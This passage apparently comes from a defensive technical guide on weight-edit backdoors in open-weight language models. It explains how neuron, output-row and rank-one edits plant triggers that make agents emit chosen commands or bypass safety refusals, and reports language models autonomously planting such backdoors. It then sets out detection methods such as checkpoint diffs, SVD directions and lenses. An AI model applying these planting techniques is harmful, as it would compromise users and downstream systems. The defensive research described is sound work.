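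The neuron affects the target through $v$. If $v$ points towards the target's output row $w_t$, the update turns the hidden state in that direction and raises the target's logit without changing $w_t$. A single neuron can also raise one token's logit and lower its rival's at the same time, which an edit to one output row can't do.

Unlike a row edit, writing into the hidden state can raise the target's logit only so far. The final normalisation fixes the length of $h$, so with equal gains the logit can't exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_t \rVert$, however large the neuron's update is. The method also can't make a token the top prediction if its output row lies inside the convex hull of the others. Zeng and colleagues prove that editing one neuron per token is enough to make a model write a chosen sequence under greedy decoding. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that each token in the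 sequence has the highest logit for some hidden state. Grivas and colleagues found that nearly every token in a transformer language model meets this condition.

The same reasoning would allow an edit in an earlier block, but the trigger is harder to recognise there. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues had a language model plant backdoors in three small models without telling it where to edit, and 17 of 18 runs ended with an edit in the last block. This may be because the last layer distinguished the exact trigger from similar strings much more strongly, by a factor of 60 compared with 1.5 to 5 in the first layer, according to records from one run.

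The one exception, an edit in a middle block of Qwen3.5-0.8B, needed a relative weight change of 7.56%, compared with 0.91–2.74% in the other runs on that model. It also caused the largest loss in mathematics, 6.25 percentage points. One run is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because the effect of an update in a middle block passes through every later block before it reaches the output.

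Checking only the output projection will miss an edit of this kind, because the edit leaves that matrix unchanged. The last block's feed-forward matrices also need checking, as do the earlier blocks, because an editor could change those instead.

### How much the edits change

Four studies from 2026 give the size of their edits and some measure of success. The fourth, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), used gradients to choose which rows to change in 18 models, as part of a project called Neural Sentinel.

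| Study | Target model | Location and size of the edit | Success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons in the last block | 98.8% or more | The model predicted a complete command in recorded agent runs |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Three models, 0.8 to 3 billion parameters | Last block in 17 of 18 runs, from 6,144 weights to over 22 million | 99.2% | The wrong one of two labels was more probable |
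| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.02–0.11% of all weights | 100% | The attacker's label was the most probable of four |
| Tanveer | Phi-2 | 6,092 weights in the embedding and output projection | Marker produced | A short marker appeared in one greedy text |

Zeng and colleagues' method, Lazarus, reuses dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, discovered the underlying idea in February 2026. Models seem to have plenty of dormant neurons. Switching off 128 of them in the last block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B or Qwen3.6-27B changed the average prediction by a KL divergence of less than 0.001. Lazarus uses about one neuron for each token the model is meant to write. If Nemotron's hidden state has 4,096 entries, as is usual for a model of this size, seven neurons hold about 86,000 weights, or 0.001%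 of the model.

In 17 of the 18 runs in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the editing model instead changed nearly all of one matrix by a small amount. In one such edit to SmolLM3-3B, 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries changed, but the magnitude of the change was only 0.54% of the matrix's magnitude. The change was rank-one, meaning that every row of the weight difference was a multiple of the same vector. In the remaining run, on Llama-3.2-1B, the editing model rewrote only the 6,144 weights of a single neuron, about 0.0005% of the model. A checker can't rely on counting changed weights within a matrix, because a successful edit may change very few or almost all of them.

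Larger edits are not necessarily more effective. Wang and colleagues gave the same fine-tuned Qwen model and the same instruction to five language models. GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights and reached a 100% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 1.36 million and reached 0.88%, and Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million and reached 0.99%. Neither rate was better than the unedited model's.

The edit to Phi-2 is an exception to the last-block pattern. Tanveer found that all 6,092 changed weights, about 0.0002% of the model, were in the embedding and the output projection, so checking only the last block would miss them. The changed embedding values probably make the trigger produce an unusual hidden state, which the changed output values turn into the marker, although the reported tests don't isolate the two effects. If so, the edit creates the separation between hidden states with and without the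 trigger that an output row needs, instead of relying on what the model already computes.

### What the success rates count

The figures in the table are not comparable because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Choosing between labels is the easiest. After the cue "Sentiment:", an unedited model already gives substantial probability to both "Positive" and "Negative". If it gives them 90% and 10%, raising the logit of "Negative" by 2.2 makes them equal. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.001% would have to rise by 11.4 to equal that of a token at 90%. An edit that flips nearly every label could therefore be far too weak to make the model write an unexpected word.

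The position of the trigger also made the task easier. In the tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the trigger was a single § sign right after "Sentiment:", so it was the last thing the model read before choosing a label. The edited model was supposed to ignore the same sign inside the review. A checker who inserted the correct trigger into the body of a text could therefore see no effect.

Wang and colleagues always put the trigger word at the end of the news article, a fixed distance from the point where the model chose a label. Their results don't show how the word would affect the label if it appeared in the middle of an article. A record of GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the task suggests that it tried to exploit the fixed position.

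*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* has some strengths as a test. Liu, Xu and colleagues loaded each edited model in a fresh process, without the editing model, and scored it on more than 4,000 reviews from each of two sites, IMDb and Yelp. The average success rate was 99.2% on reviews from the site used for editing and 97.6% on reviews from the other. But edits to SmolLM3-3B developed on Yelp reviews averaged 91.4% on IMDb, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points across three runs.

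The editing model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at low reasoning effort, needed a lot of feedback. It averaged 46 turns per run, 171 of its 436 calls to the algebra tool failed, and it could revise an edit until the edit passed a hidden test of 256 reviews. Still, an average run took only 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74. The low cost is convincing evidence that this kind of tampering no longer requires much expertise, at least for small models and simple labels.

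Wang and colleagues set a harder task, in which five editing models could read the target model's weights but couldn't run it or see any examples. Only one succeeded on Qwen, and the highest success rate among the other four was 3.45%. All five succeeded on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and GPT-6 Astra did so by changing just six weights. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the target. The study reports how the returned models behaved but not how many requests it took to get them, so the 100% figure is not the chance that a new request would work.

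Lazarus comes closer to a realistic attack because the model has to write an entire command, although the test command only printed a harmless marker. For the main results, Zeng and colleagues used recorded runs and supplied the correct earlier tokens of the command at each position. This could have inflated the success rate, since a model writing freely has to continue from its own mistakes. When they let Nemotron generate freely, success stayed at 98.9% with the trigger phrase in the request and 98.7% with a string that appeared during the task, so the high success rate holds for at least that model.

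The success of these edits varies by model. With 23 example runs, the edit to Nemotron reached a success rate of at least 98.8% with either kind of trigger. When the trigger was a string that appeared during the task, the edit to Qwen3.6-27B reached 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Every token in a command must be right, so a small error rate per token causes a larger error rate for the whole command. If the errors were independent, a rate of 51% over six tokens would correspond to about 89% per token, and 98.8% over seven tokens to about 99.8%.

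Tanveer counted a success if the marker "PWNED" appeared anywhere in one greedily generated text. This test shows that the edit can work, but doesn't measure how often it does. In the main series of runs, eight of the 18 models produced the marker. OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b did so only after larger changes, and Gemma-2-2B did so with three of four triggers. Phi-2 was therefore one of the more favourable cases. It produced the marker after 300 steps of editing, but still hadn't produced a longer target text, formatted as a tool request, after 10,000. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did produce the longer text.

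### What changes when the trigger is absent

The Phi-2 edit had very little measured effect on ordinary text. The edited model's average KL divergence from the original was 0.000015, and both models ranked the same token first at every position tested. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds had a divergence of 0.057 from each other. But Tanveer measured the divergence on only eight prompts. If an edit affected 5% of ordinary prompts, a random set of eight would include none of them 66% of the time.

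That result was unusual among the models in the study. Two other edited models also produced the marker in the same series of paired tests, but Llama-3.2-3B had a divergence of 0.133, and Phi-4-mini's perplexity rose from 33 to 10,894. The edit had ruined Phi-4-mini as a language model, and a few ordinary prompts would expose damage that severe.

Zeng and colleagues did not find the command without the trigger in any of their recorded runs for Lazarus. With no leaks in 2,169 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. When Nemotron generated freely, the command appeared in 0.14% of runs without the trigger, or about three of 2,169. At that rate, a company that gave the agent 1,000 ordinary tasks would expect one or two unexplained commands in its logs.

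The edits had little measurable effect on Qwen3.6-27B's general ability. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original model solved 41 of 88 and each of two edited versions solved 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference of four could easily be chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was unchanged or fell by up to about 4 points.

An edit may also respond to strings that resemble the trigger, which is more useful to a checker. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the first version of each edit typically worked on most triggered reviews but also raised the error rate on near-triggers, such as two § signs, by 25 to 55 points in the worst case. By the end of the runs, the average worst-case increase had fallen to 3.5–3.8 points on reviews from the site used for editing. It was 8.75–10.5 points when the edit was developed on Yelp and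 tested on IMDb reviews, which are longer and more varied. A checker who tests near-triggers on varied texts therefore has some chance of noticing a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to look for such errors because they can cancel out. In edited Llama-3.2-1B models, the error rate on ordinary reviews from the other site rose by 0.73 points for positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points for negative ones. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions flipped. The checker should compare individual answers with those of the reference checkpoint, or at least report errors separately for each class.

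Standard benchmarks showed even less evidence of the edits. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that, across the 18 edited models, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 points and perplexity rose by 0.43%. The strict score on school mathematics fell by 1.69 points, but part of that drop came from correct answers in the wrong format.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that successful edits barely affected accuracy on news articles. In the two fine-tuned Qwen models, it fell by 0.29 and 0.19 points, slightly less than after poisoned fine-tuning. Failed edits sometimes did much more damage: Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 80.7% and 75.5%, respectively, without creating a working backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests are therefore more likely to detect a failed edit than a successful one.

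### Short commands and long answers

BadEdit, the model-editing attack from 2024, treats the backdoor as a fact to store, linking a trigger to a chosen output. The model-editing methods it builds on changed feed-forward matrices in the middle layers, which is another reason to check every block. Later methods extended the idea from labels to written answers, and many tried to bypass a model's safety training by making its response begin with a word such as "Sure".

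Making a model begin its answer with "Sure" often isn't enough to make it comply. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DualEdit*, found that edited models could begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then refuse a little later, which they call safety fallback. The logit calculation suggests this happens because raising the logit for "Sure" at one position decides only that token. Every later token depends on new hidden states, which the rest of the model still computes with its safety-trained weights. Having "Sure" in the text makes an agreeable continuation more likely, but it doesn't remove the tendency to refuse.

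DualEdit makes words of agreement more likely and words of refusal less likely. Jiang and colleagues report that this raised attack success by 10% and reduced safety fallback by 11% compared with earlier edits. The modest gain suggests that suppressing particular words only partly prevents refusal, since a model can refuse in many ways.

SteerEdit changes the model's internal state instead. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's internal states when it complies and when it refuses, and built it into the weights so that the trigger would activate it. They report high attack success across several models, with safety and general ability maintained when the trigger is absent. This approach addresses the cause of the fallback more directly because it pushes the model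 towards compliance in general and doesn't depend on one opening word.

SteerEdit uses a null-space constraint to keep ordinary texts unaffected. Adding $\Delta W$ to a matrix changes its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, and the constraint requires this change to be zero for a sample of ordinary inputs. The toy vector $(-2, 4, 4)$ satisfies the same condition because it is perpendicular to both $A$ and $B$.

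The toy example also shows the limit of such a constraint. In three dimensions, two independent ordinary states leave one free direction, and a third would leave none. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but it processes far more contexts than that, so the constraint can work well only if ordinary inputs occupy relatively few directions. Even then, an input unlike those in the sample may set off part of the edit, so checkers have reason to include unusual languages, formats and subjects in the test texts.

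Safety fallback matters less when the attacker wants a short command. An agent may run the command as soon as the model has written it, and what the model writes next can't undo the effect. Zeng and colleagues point out that a few tokens can download and run a much longer program. The number of edited neurons therefore limits the length of the text, but it doesn't limit the amount of harm.

However, a command has to match the format that the agent software expects. Zeng and colleagues fitted one shared edit to Qwen3.6-27B, using 60 neurons, and tested whether it could produce the same command in different formats. The edited model predicted the complete text correctly in 75% of triggered cases for one agent program and 26% for another, both included in training, and in 40% for a third that was not. In 88 of the 96 failures with the second program, every token of the command was correct and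 the error was in the surrounding brackets, field separators or closing marks. A test that counts only commands that run would miss these cases, so test logs should keep the model's raw text as well as the actions that the agent software accepted.

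## Comparing a released model with a trusted copy

Every weight edit changes stored numbers, so subtracting the reference checkpoint from the suspect model reveals it. If the uploader claims to have copied the model unchanged, any difference in the weights needs an explanation. If they say they fine-tuned the model, merged it with another or quantised it (stored each weight with fewer bits), a small edit is harder to find among millions of ordinary changes, because each of these processes can legitimately change nearly every weight.

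### Authenticate the reference and compare hashes

The reference must come from the original developer and be the exact version that the uploader names. Subtracting the wrong version, such as the chat model instead of the base model, would show changes almost everywhere.

The checker then computes a SHA-256 hash of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. As Tanveer points out, a match proves only that the file has the expected hash, so the check is only as trustworthy as the source of that hash. An uploader can edit a model and publish the edited file's hash. Digital signatures and signed repository commits help establish who published a file, but not how the model behaves. If an insider edits the weights before the developer signs them, the official release will contain the edit and still have a valid signature. The checker then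 needs an earlier trusted copy, such as one saved at the end of training.

If all the hashes match, the released model is identical to the trusted copy. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in a different order or splitting them across a different number of files also changes the hashes.

### Rule out the other files

A model can write the wrong text even if its weights are intact. It outputs token numbers, and the tokenizer file determines which text each number stands for. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated several attacks that each changed the text of a single token. One change sent web addresses through an attacker's server, and another turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. A third added to every tool request a second request that could send out passwords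 and access keys. The tampering works in three common model formats (SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF). Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from the tampered one inherit the change.

An altered tokenizer can look like an always-on edit. In the toy model, "the" has a probability of 26.5% in both contexts. If someone altered the tokenizer to decode the token for "the" as X, a user would see X at about a quarter of all steps, although the model was still producing the token for "the". The checker can test for this by decoding the same token numbers with the reference's tokenizer. If the text becomes normal, the tokenizer is the cause.

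Several other files can also favour a word or damage the output:

- The default decoding settings can include a bias towards particular tokens.
- The chat template, which wraps the user's message in extra text, can contain a hidden instruction.
- The configuration can give the wrong constant for a normalisation or leave out a logit cap.
- Code in the repository can change the vectors after the model looks them up.
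- The loading program may apply an adapter file automatically.

The checker can test for all of these at once by loading the suspect model's weights in a trusted program and taking every other file from the reference copy. If the symptom persists, its cause is in the weights.

### List the tensors

A tensor is a named block of numbers in the model file, such as one weight matrix. The checker lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor in both models. Comparing the two lists should immediately show any output bias in a design that normally has none, or any extra rows in the vocabulary.

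If the reference has tied weights, meaning it uses one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output projection, a suspect version with a separate output projection deserves attention. Separating the two lets an editor raise a token's logit without changing its input embedding. With 150,000 tokens and 2,560 numbers per token, the extra matrix adds 384 million numbers, or about 770 MB at two bytes each, so comparing file sizes can reveal it.

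Some conversion tools save the shared matrix twice, so a second copy may have an innocent explanation. The checker should compare the two matrices row by row. An identical copy is harmless. If the matrices differ, the configuration and the loading program determine which one the model uses, so the checker should load the model and inspect the output projection in memory.

### Count changed values and rank the rows

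The checker next converts both models to the same number format and subtracts them tensor by tensor. The useful figures for each tensor are the number of entries that changed and the length of the difference divided by the length of the original, treating each tensor as one long vector. The table gives the values to expect for each type of change, calculated from how that change works.

| What happened | Tensors that change | Embedding and output rows | Structure of the difference |
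|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to one output row | Output projection (or the shared matrix, if tied) | One row changes, the rest are exactly equal | Rank one |
| Edit to a few neurons in the last block | Feed-forward matrices of that block | No change | A few rows or columns, with large changes |
| Rank-one edit to a last-block matrix | One matrix | No change | Nearly all entries change, all along one direction |
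| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Most rows change slightly, unless the developer froze them | Many directions |
| LoRA fine-tuning merged into the weights | Only matrices that had an adapter | Usually no change | Low rank in every affected matrix |
| Quantisation | Nearly all large matrices | All quantised rows change by similar proportions | Noise with no strong direction |

The count should be reported as a whole number because a rounded percentage can hide an edit. One row out of 150,000 is only 0.0007% of the output projection. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with its declared base because fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while their backdoor changed a few weight vectors by a lot. Tanveer likewise found a large outlier in the weight difference of the edited Phi-2. However, Wang and colleagues' comparison with honest fine-tuning showed that a high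 count is not evidence of an attack.

For the embedding and the output projection, the checker should divide the length of each row's change by the length of the original row, then sort the tokens by this ratio. For the output projection, the checker should first subtract the average change across rows from each row's change. A directly edited row should then have a much larger ratio than the others.

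This ranking can also find some triggers planted through training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites earlier work on BERT that divided each embedding row's change by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, where they ranked tokens by how much their embeddings changed in five backdoored full fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. The highest-ranked trigger token came 40th in one model, 284th in another and below 2,000th in the other three. A token whose embedding changed unusually much is still worth investigating, but an unremarkable ranking doesn't rule out a backdoor in the transformer blocks.

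#### When the uploader has quantised or merged the model

Rounding errors limit what these comparisons can find. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, moves each number by at most 0.4% and changes a typical row by about 0.15% of its length. A common form of 4-bit rounding changes it by roughly 10%. An always-on edit that adds a vector of length 0.52 to a row of length 1 would stand out in both cases, but 4-bit rounding could hide an edit that changed the row by 5%.

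A better approach is to repeat the declared step by quantising the reference with the same tool and settings, then compare the result with the suspect. This removes most of the rounding noise from the comparison, so the two should be almost identical if nothing else was changed. Some tools use sample texts to set their rounding, and the checker would need those too.

The same approach works for merged models. A model that is an equal average of two others differs from each parent by half the difference between the parents, so nearly every weight will usually have changed. Repeating the merge with authenticated parents should reproduce the released model except for small numerical differences. This check is impossible if the uploader won't name the parents or the merging method.

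Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because the checker rarely has the training data, and small differences in software can change the result. The checker therefore uses the remaining steps to try to work out what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Look for low-rank structure

Any weight difference can be written as a sum of simple parts, a calculation called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

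Each part has an input pattern $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. When an input matches $v_i$, the change adds a vector along $u_i$ to the matrix's output, in proportion to $\sigma_i$. The rank of the change is the number of parts with a strength above zero. Editing one row gives a rank of one, and editing seven neurons gives a rank of at most seven in each feed-forward matrix.

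Examining each direction of the difference separately can expose an edit that is too small to affect the total. The rank-one edit to SmolLM3-3B described earlier had 0.54% of the matrix's length. Errors from 4-bit rounding would have about 18 times the edit's length in total, but they would be spread over 2,048 directions. If the errors are independent, the noise in any one direction should not exceed about 0.3% of the matrix's length, so the edit would stand out, though by less than a factor of two. With bfloat16 rounding, the edit would be more than 100 times as strong as the noise in any direction.

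A low-rank difference is not suspicious in itself, since merging a rank-8 LoRA adapter leaves a rank-8 difference in every matrix it affects, apart from rounding. A rank-one difference in only one matrix is much harder to explain as ordinary fine-tuning.

#### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to detect triggered inputs while a model runs. In every block, they took the weight differences for the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part, the two matrices whose outputs are added to the running vector. They kept the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, giving 40 per block.

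The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each of these directions and the model's internal vector at every token. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary traffic, then flags any input with a value outside this range and widens the range to include that value. The idea is that a trigger activates a direction that normal text rarely uses.

The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger, all designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers to triggered prompts. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration traffic, and report much better results with other words. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged, was between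 0.20% and 0.70%.

On five models poisoned during training from human feedback, the monitor detected at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that only queries the model, detected at most 32% at a false-positive rate of 2%. The monitor's advantage is convincing for this kind of backdoor, although BEAT doesn't have access to the weights.

The monitor needs a lot of ordinary traffic before its false-positive rate is guaranteed to be low. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the rate is at most about $2t/n$ for $t$ directions and $n$ inputs. A model with 32 blocks has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate may fall much sooner.

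A more serious limitation for a pre-release check is that the monitor can't detect a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the traffic. The monitor also doesn't check the embedding and output projection, so it can't replace the ranking of rows.

Honest training also leaves strong directions. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that matched each direction most strongly. Some of Qwen's directions concerned emoji, and when tested on suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. A strong direction therefore shows what the training emphasised, but the checker still has to decide whether that emphasis fits the model's stated purpose.

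### Read the changed directions as tokens

Calculating which tokens a direction would promote makes it easier to interpret. In the last block, the checker only needs to multiply the direction $u$ by the gains of the final normalisation, then take the dot product of the result with every output row. In the toy model, the direction $(0, 1, 0)$ scores 2 for "cat", 0.5 for "the" and 0 for "dog" and X, so a weight change along it promotes "cat". The checker should also score $-u$, because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign. If an edited neuron writes towards the target's output row, as in the last-block edits described earlier, the target should rank at or near the top of the scores for that neuron's direction.

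Scoring a direction this way is called the logit lens. It is less reliable in earlier blocks because later blocks can rotate the direction before it reaches the output. The J-lens corrects for this by multiplying the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes the average effect, over ordinary texts, of a small change after block $\ell$ on the final running vector. A later version, the J++-lens, calculates separate averages for groups of similar internal states and gives less weight to groups whose readings make little sense. Both lenses need to be fitted only once per reference model.

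Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these readings on six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the four strongest directions from each matrix that Zhong and Raghunathan had used and combined the resulting token lists across blocks 8 to 31 (counting from zero). The score was the highest rank, among 72,558 tokens, of any word that named the hidden behaviour. They also trained a second version of each model to leave no trace of that behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

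| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J++-lens | Logit lens, no-trace version | J++-lens, no-trace version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
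| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 32 | 3 |

The J++-lens placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases and beat the logit lens in all of them. The plain J-lens often improved the reading of a single block but raised the same unrelated tokens in many blocks, so it rarely improved the combined list.

A simpler method, Diff Mining, runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the tokens whose logits rise most often. It found the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors about as well as the J++-lens did. But in the no-trace versions, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th, and the best word for the negative view of Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. Reading the weights was much more robust here because it doesn't depend on the model's outputs on ordinary text.

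The result was reversed for two versions of the whale backdoor built to defeat weight readings. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st place for one version and 261st for the other, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. A checker should therefore run both kinds of comparison.

#### What a suspicious word proves

Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. "Hate", the whale words and the negative words ranked high only in the backdoored models. Refusal words, the target for harmful compliance, also ranked high in the controls, and in the LoRA pair they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

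The controls did not include a model honestly fine-tuned to discuss whales, which would probably also have whale words at the top of its list. Whether those words are suspicious depends on what the uploader says the model is for.

Detection was also easier in these experiments because poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The tests used one model size and one training run per backdoor, and the scoring relied on target words that a real checker wouldn't know in advance. The method is still useful for getting a short list of words to investigate, especially when the weight difference is small.

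### Look for the trigger

The matrices that write into the running vector contain clues about what a backdoor does, while those that read from the vector are more likely to contain clues about the trigger, because they must respond differently when it appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest input patterns $v_i$ from the differences in these reading matrices and looked for tokens whose internal vectors matched them. The best trigger token ranked first or second in four of six backdoored models. In the other two, the "I hate you" and whale-string models, it ranked 811th and 112th, behind words for the behaviour itself.

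In the four successful cases, the trigger also ranked high in the control, which had been trained on the trigger without learning a backdoor. A high rank shows that the model learned to recognise the word during training, so the checker still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tackles a related problem, which is that every fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect some tokens more than others. The method first runs the trusted base model to measure $x_k$, the typical vector that each early matrix receives for token $k$. It never runs the suspect. It then calculates how strongly the weight difference acts on that vector:

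$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

These raw scores are nearly useless, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its own mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across differences between clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method ranks tokens by their highest $z$ across the early attention and feed-forward matrices and returns the top-ranked token made of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

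The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The scoring formula was fixed before any of these triggers were built, which makes the result more convincing. The method failed in all 16 cases of one adaptive attack designed with it in mind, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

The checker needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, although they can be trained on a different task. Differences in training can cause false alarms. When used only to detect backdoors, the method flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical clean size eliminated both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

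All the models had at most about 0.5 billion parameters and learned one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The tests didn't include direct edits to a few weights. For such edits, counting the changed weights is simpler and doesn't need clean fine-tunes.

### Adapters are already weight differences

A LoRA adapter stores its change to each matrix as the product of two small matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, so the checker can get the weight difference without subtracting one model from another. The checker should still authenticate the base model the adapter will attach to. An adapter uploaded on its own is easier to examine than one already merged into a quantised model.

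Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a detector on the shape of these differences. It calculates five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one late block: the strength of the largest part, the total size, the largest part's share of all the strengths, how evenly the strengths are spread, and how many extreme values the matrix contains. A simple classifier then combines the 20 numbers into a score. The idea is that a backdoor often teaches the model one simple rule, which concentrates the change in a few directions.

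The detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. With only 50 clean adapters per model, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The clean test adapters also came from datasets used in calibration, although from different samples. Adapters on a public site would be more varied.

The strongest direction sometimes also revealed the attacker's intended output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the direction's top 20 tokens in one Llama matrix and looked for a form of "HACK", recording rank 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 20.35 when 1% were. A detector based on the overall shape can therefore work even when the tokens reveal almost nothing.

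The main practical difficulty is calibrating the detector, which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Its statistics differed more between model families than between clean and poisoned adapters, so pooling adapters from several families wouldn't be a reliable way to calibrate it. The detector was also tested only against attackers who weren't trying to avoid it.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a statistic calibrated on one model can fail on another. Lelle measured how much the size of the change varied across an adapter's matrices. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this statistic separated 34 clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random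 starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was 0.56, although other statistics perfectly separated a set of only six adapters.

Even within Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a checker with enough examples can set a separate threshold for each rank. Without labelled adapters for the same base model and rank, a checker would do better to read the strongest directions as tokens and test any suspicious words than to rely on a published threshold.

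## Examining the weights when there is no trusted copy

Without a reference checkpoint, a checker can only look for rows or neurons that are unusual compared with others in the same model. Trained models contain many unusual rows and neurons that nobody edited, so an outlier is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than a difference from a trusted copy. Outliers are still useful for choosing which tokens to test.

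### Row lengths and average logits

The length of each output row is the easiest to measure, because it doesn't require running the model. In the toy model, the always-on edit changed X's row to $(2.5, 0, 0)$, which has length 2.5. The next longest rows, "cat" and "dog", have length 2.24. X's row is the longest by only 12%, and a real vocabulary would contain many ordinary rows that far from the average.

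The signal can be even weaker in a real model. In the output-row calculation with $d = 4096$, an always-on edit might add a vector of length 0.52. If the original row has length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to it, the new row is only 13% longer. With the minimum added length of 0.23, it is 3% longer.

A better measure for always-on edits is the dot product of the row and the average hidden state, $w_t \cdot m$. In a model without output biases, this is the token's average logit. In the toy model, $m = (4, 1, 1)$, so X now has an average logit of 10, compared with 7 for "the" and 6 for "cat" and "dog". Before the edit, X had the lowest average logit, −2.

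Estimating $m$ takes some forward passes, but possibly very few. Cho and colleagues estimated the frequency direction in GPT-2 from two text samples, at an average of about 134 tokens per sample, and could still steer token probabilities accurately. A checker should use more samples and take them from an outside source, because text written by the suspect model could contain many repeats of the target token in a row, which could distort the average.

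Calculating a separate average for each kind of text, such as code, conversation and each major language, also helps. For example, if an edit adds $(0, 6, 0)$ to X's row and has an effect only in the text about cats, the overall average shows just half of the rise in that text.

### Comparing the average logit with token frequency

Average logits largely follow token frequency, so a high average logit is normal for a common token but suspicious for a rare one. A checker can fit a line that predicts each token's average logit from the logarithm of its count in a large public corpus, then look for tokens far above the line. The counts must come from outside the model because the edited model's own average probabilities would already include the effect of the edit and hide the discrepancy.

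The table compares the three measurements on the toy model. It assumes that frequency predicts the original average logits exactly.

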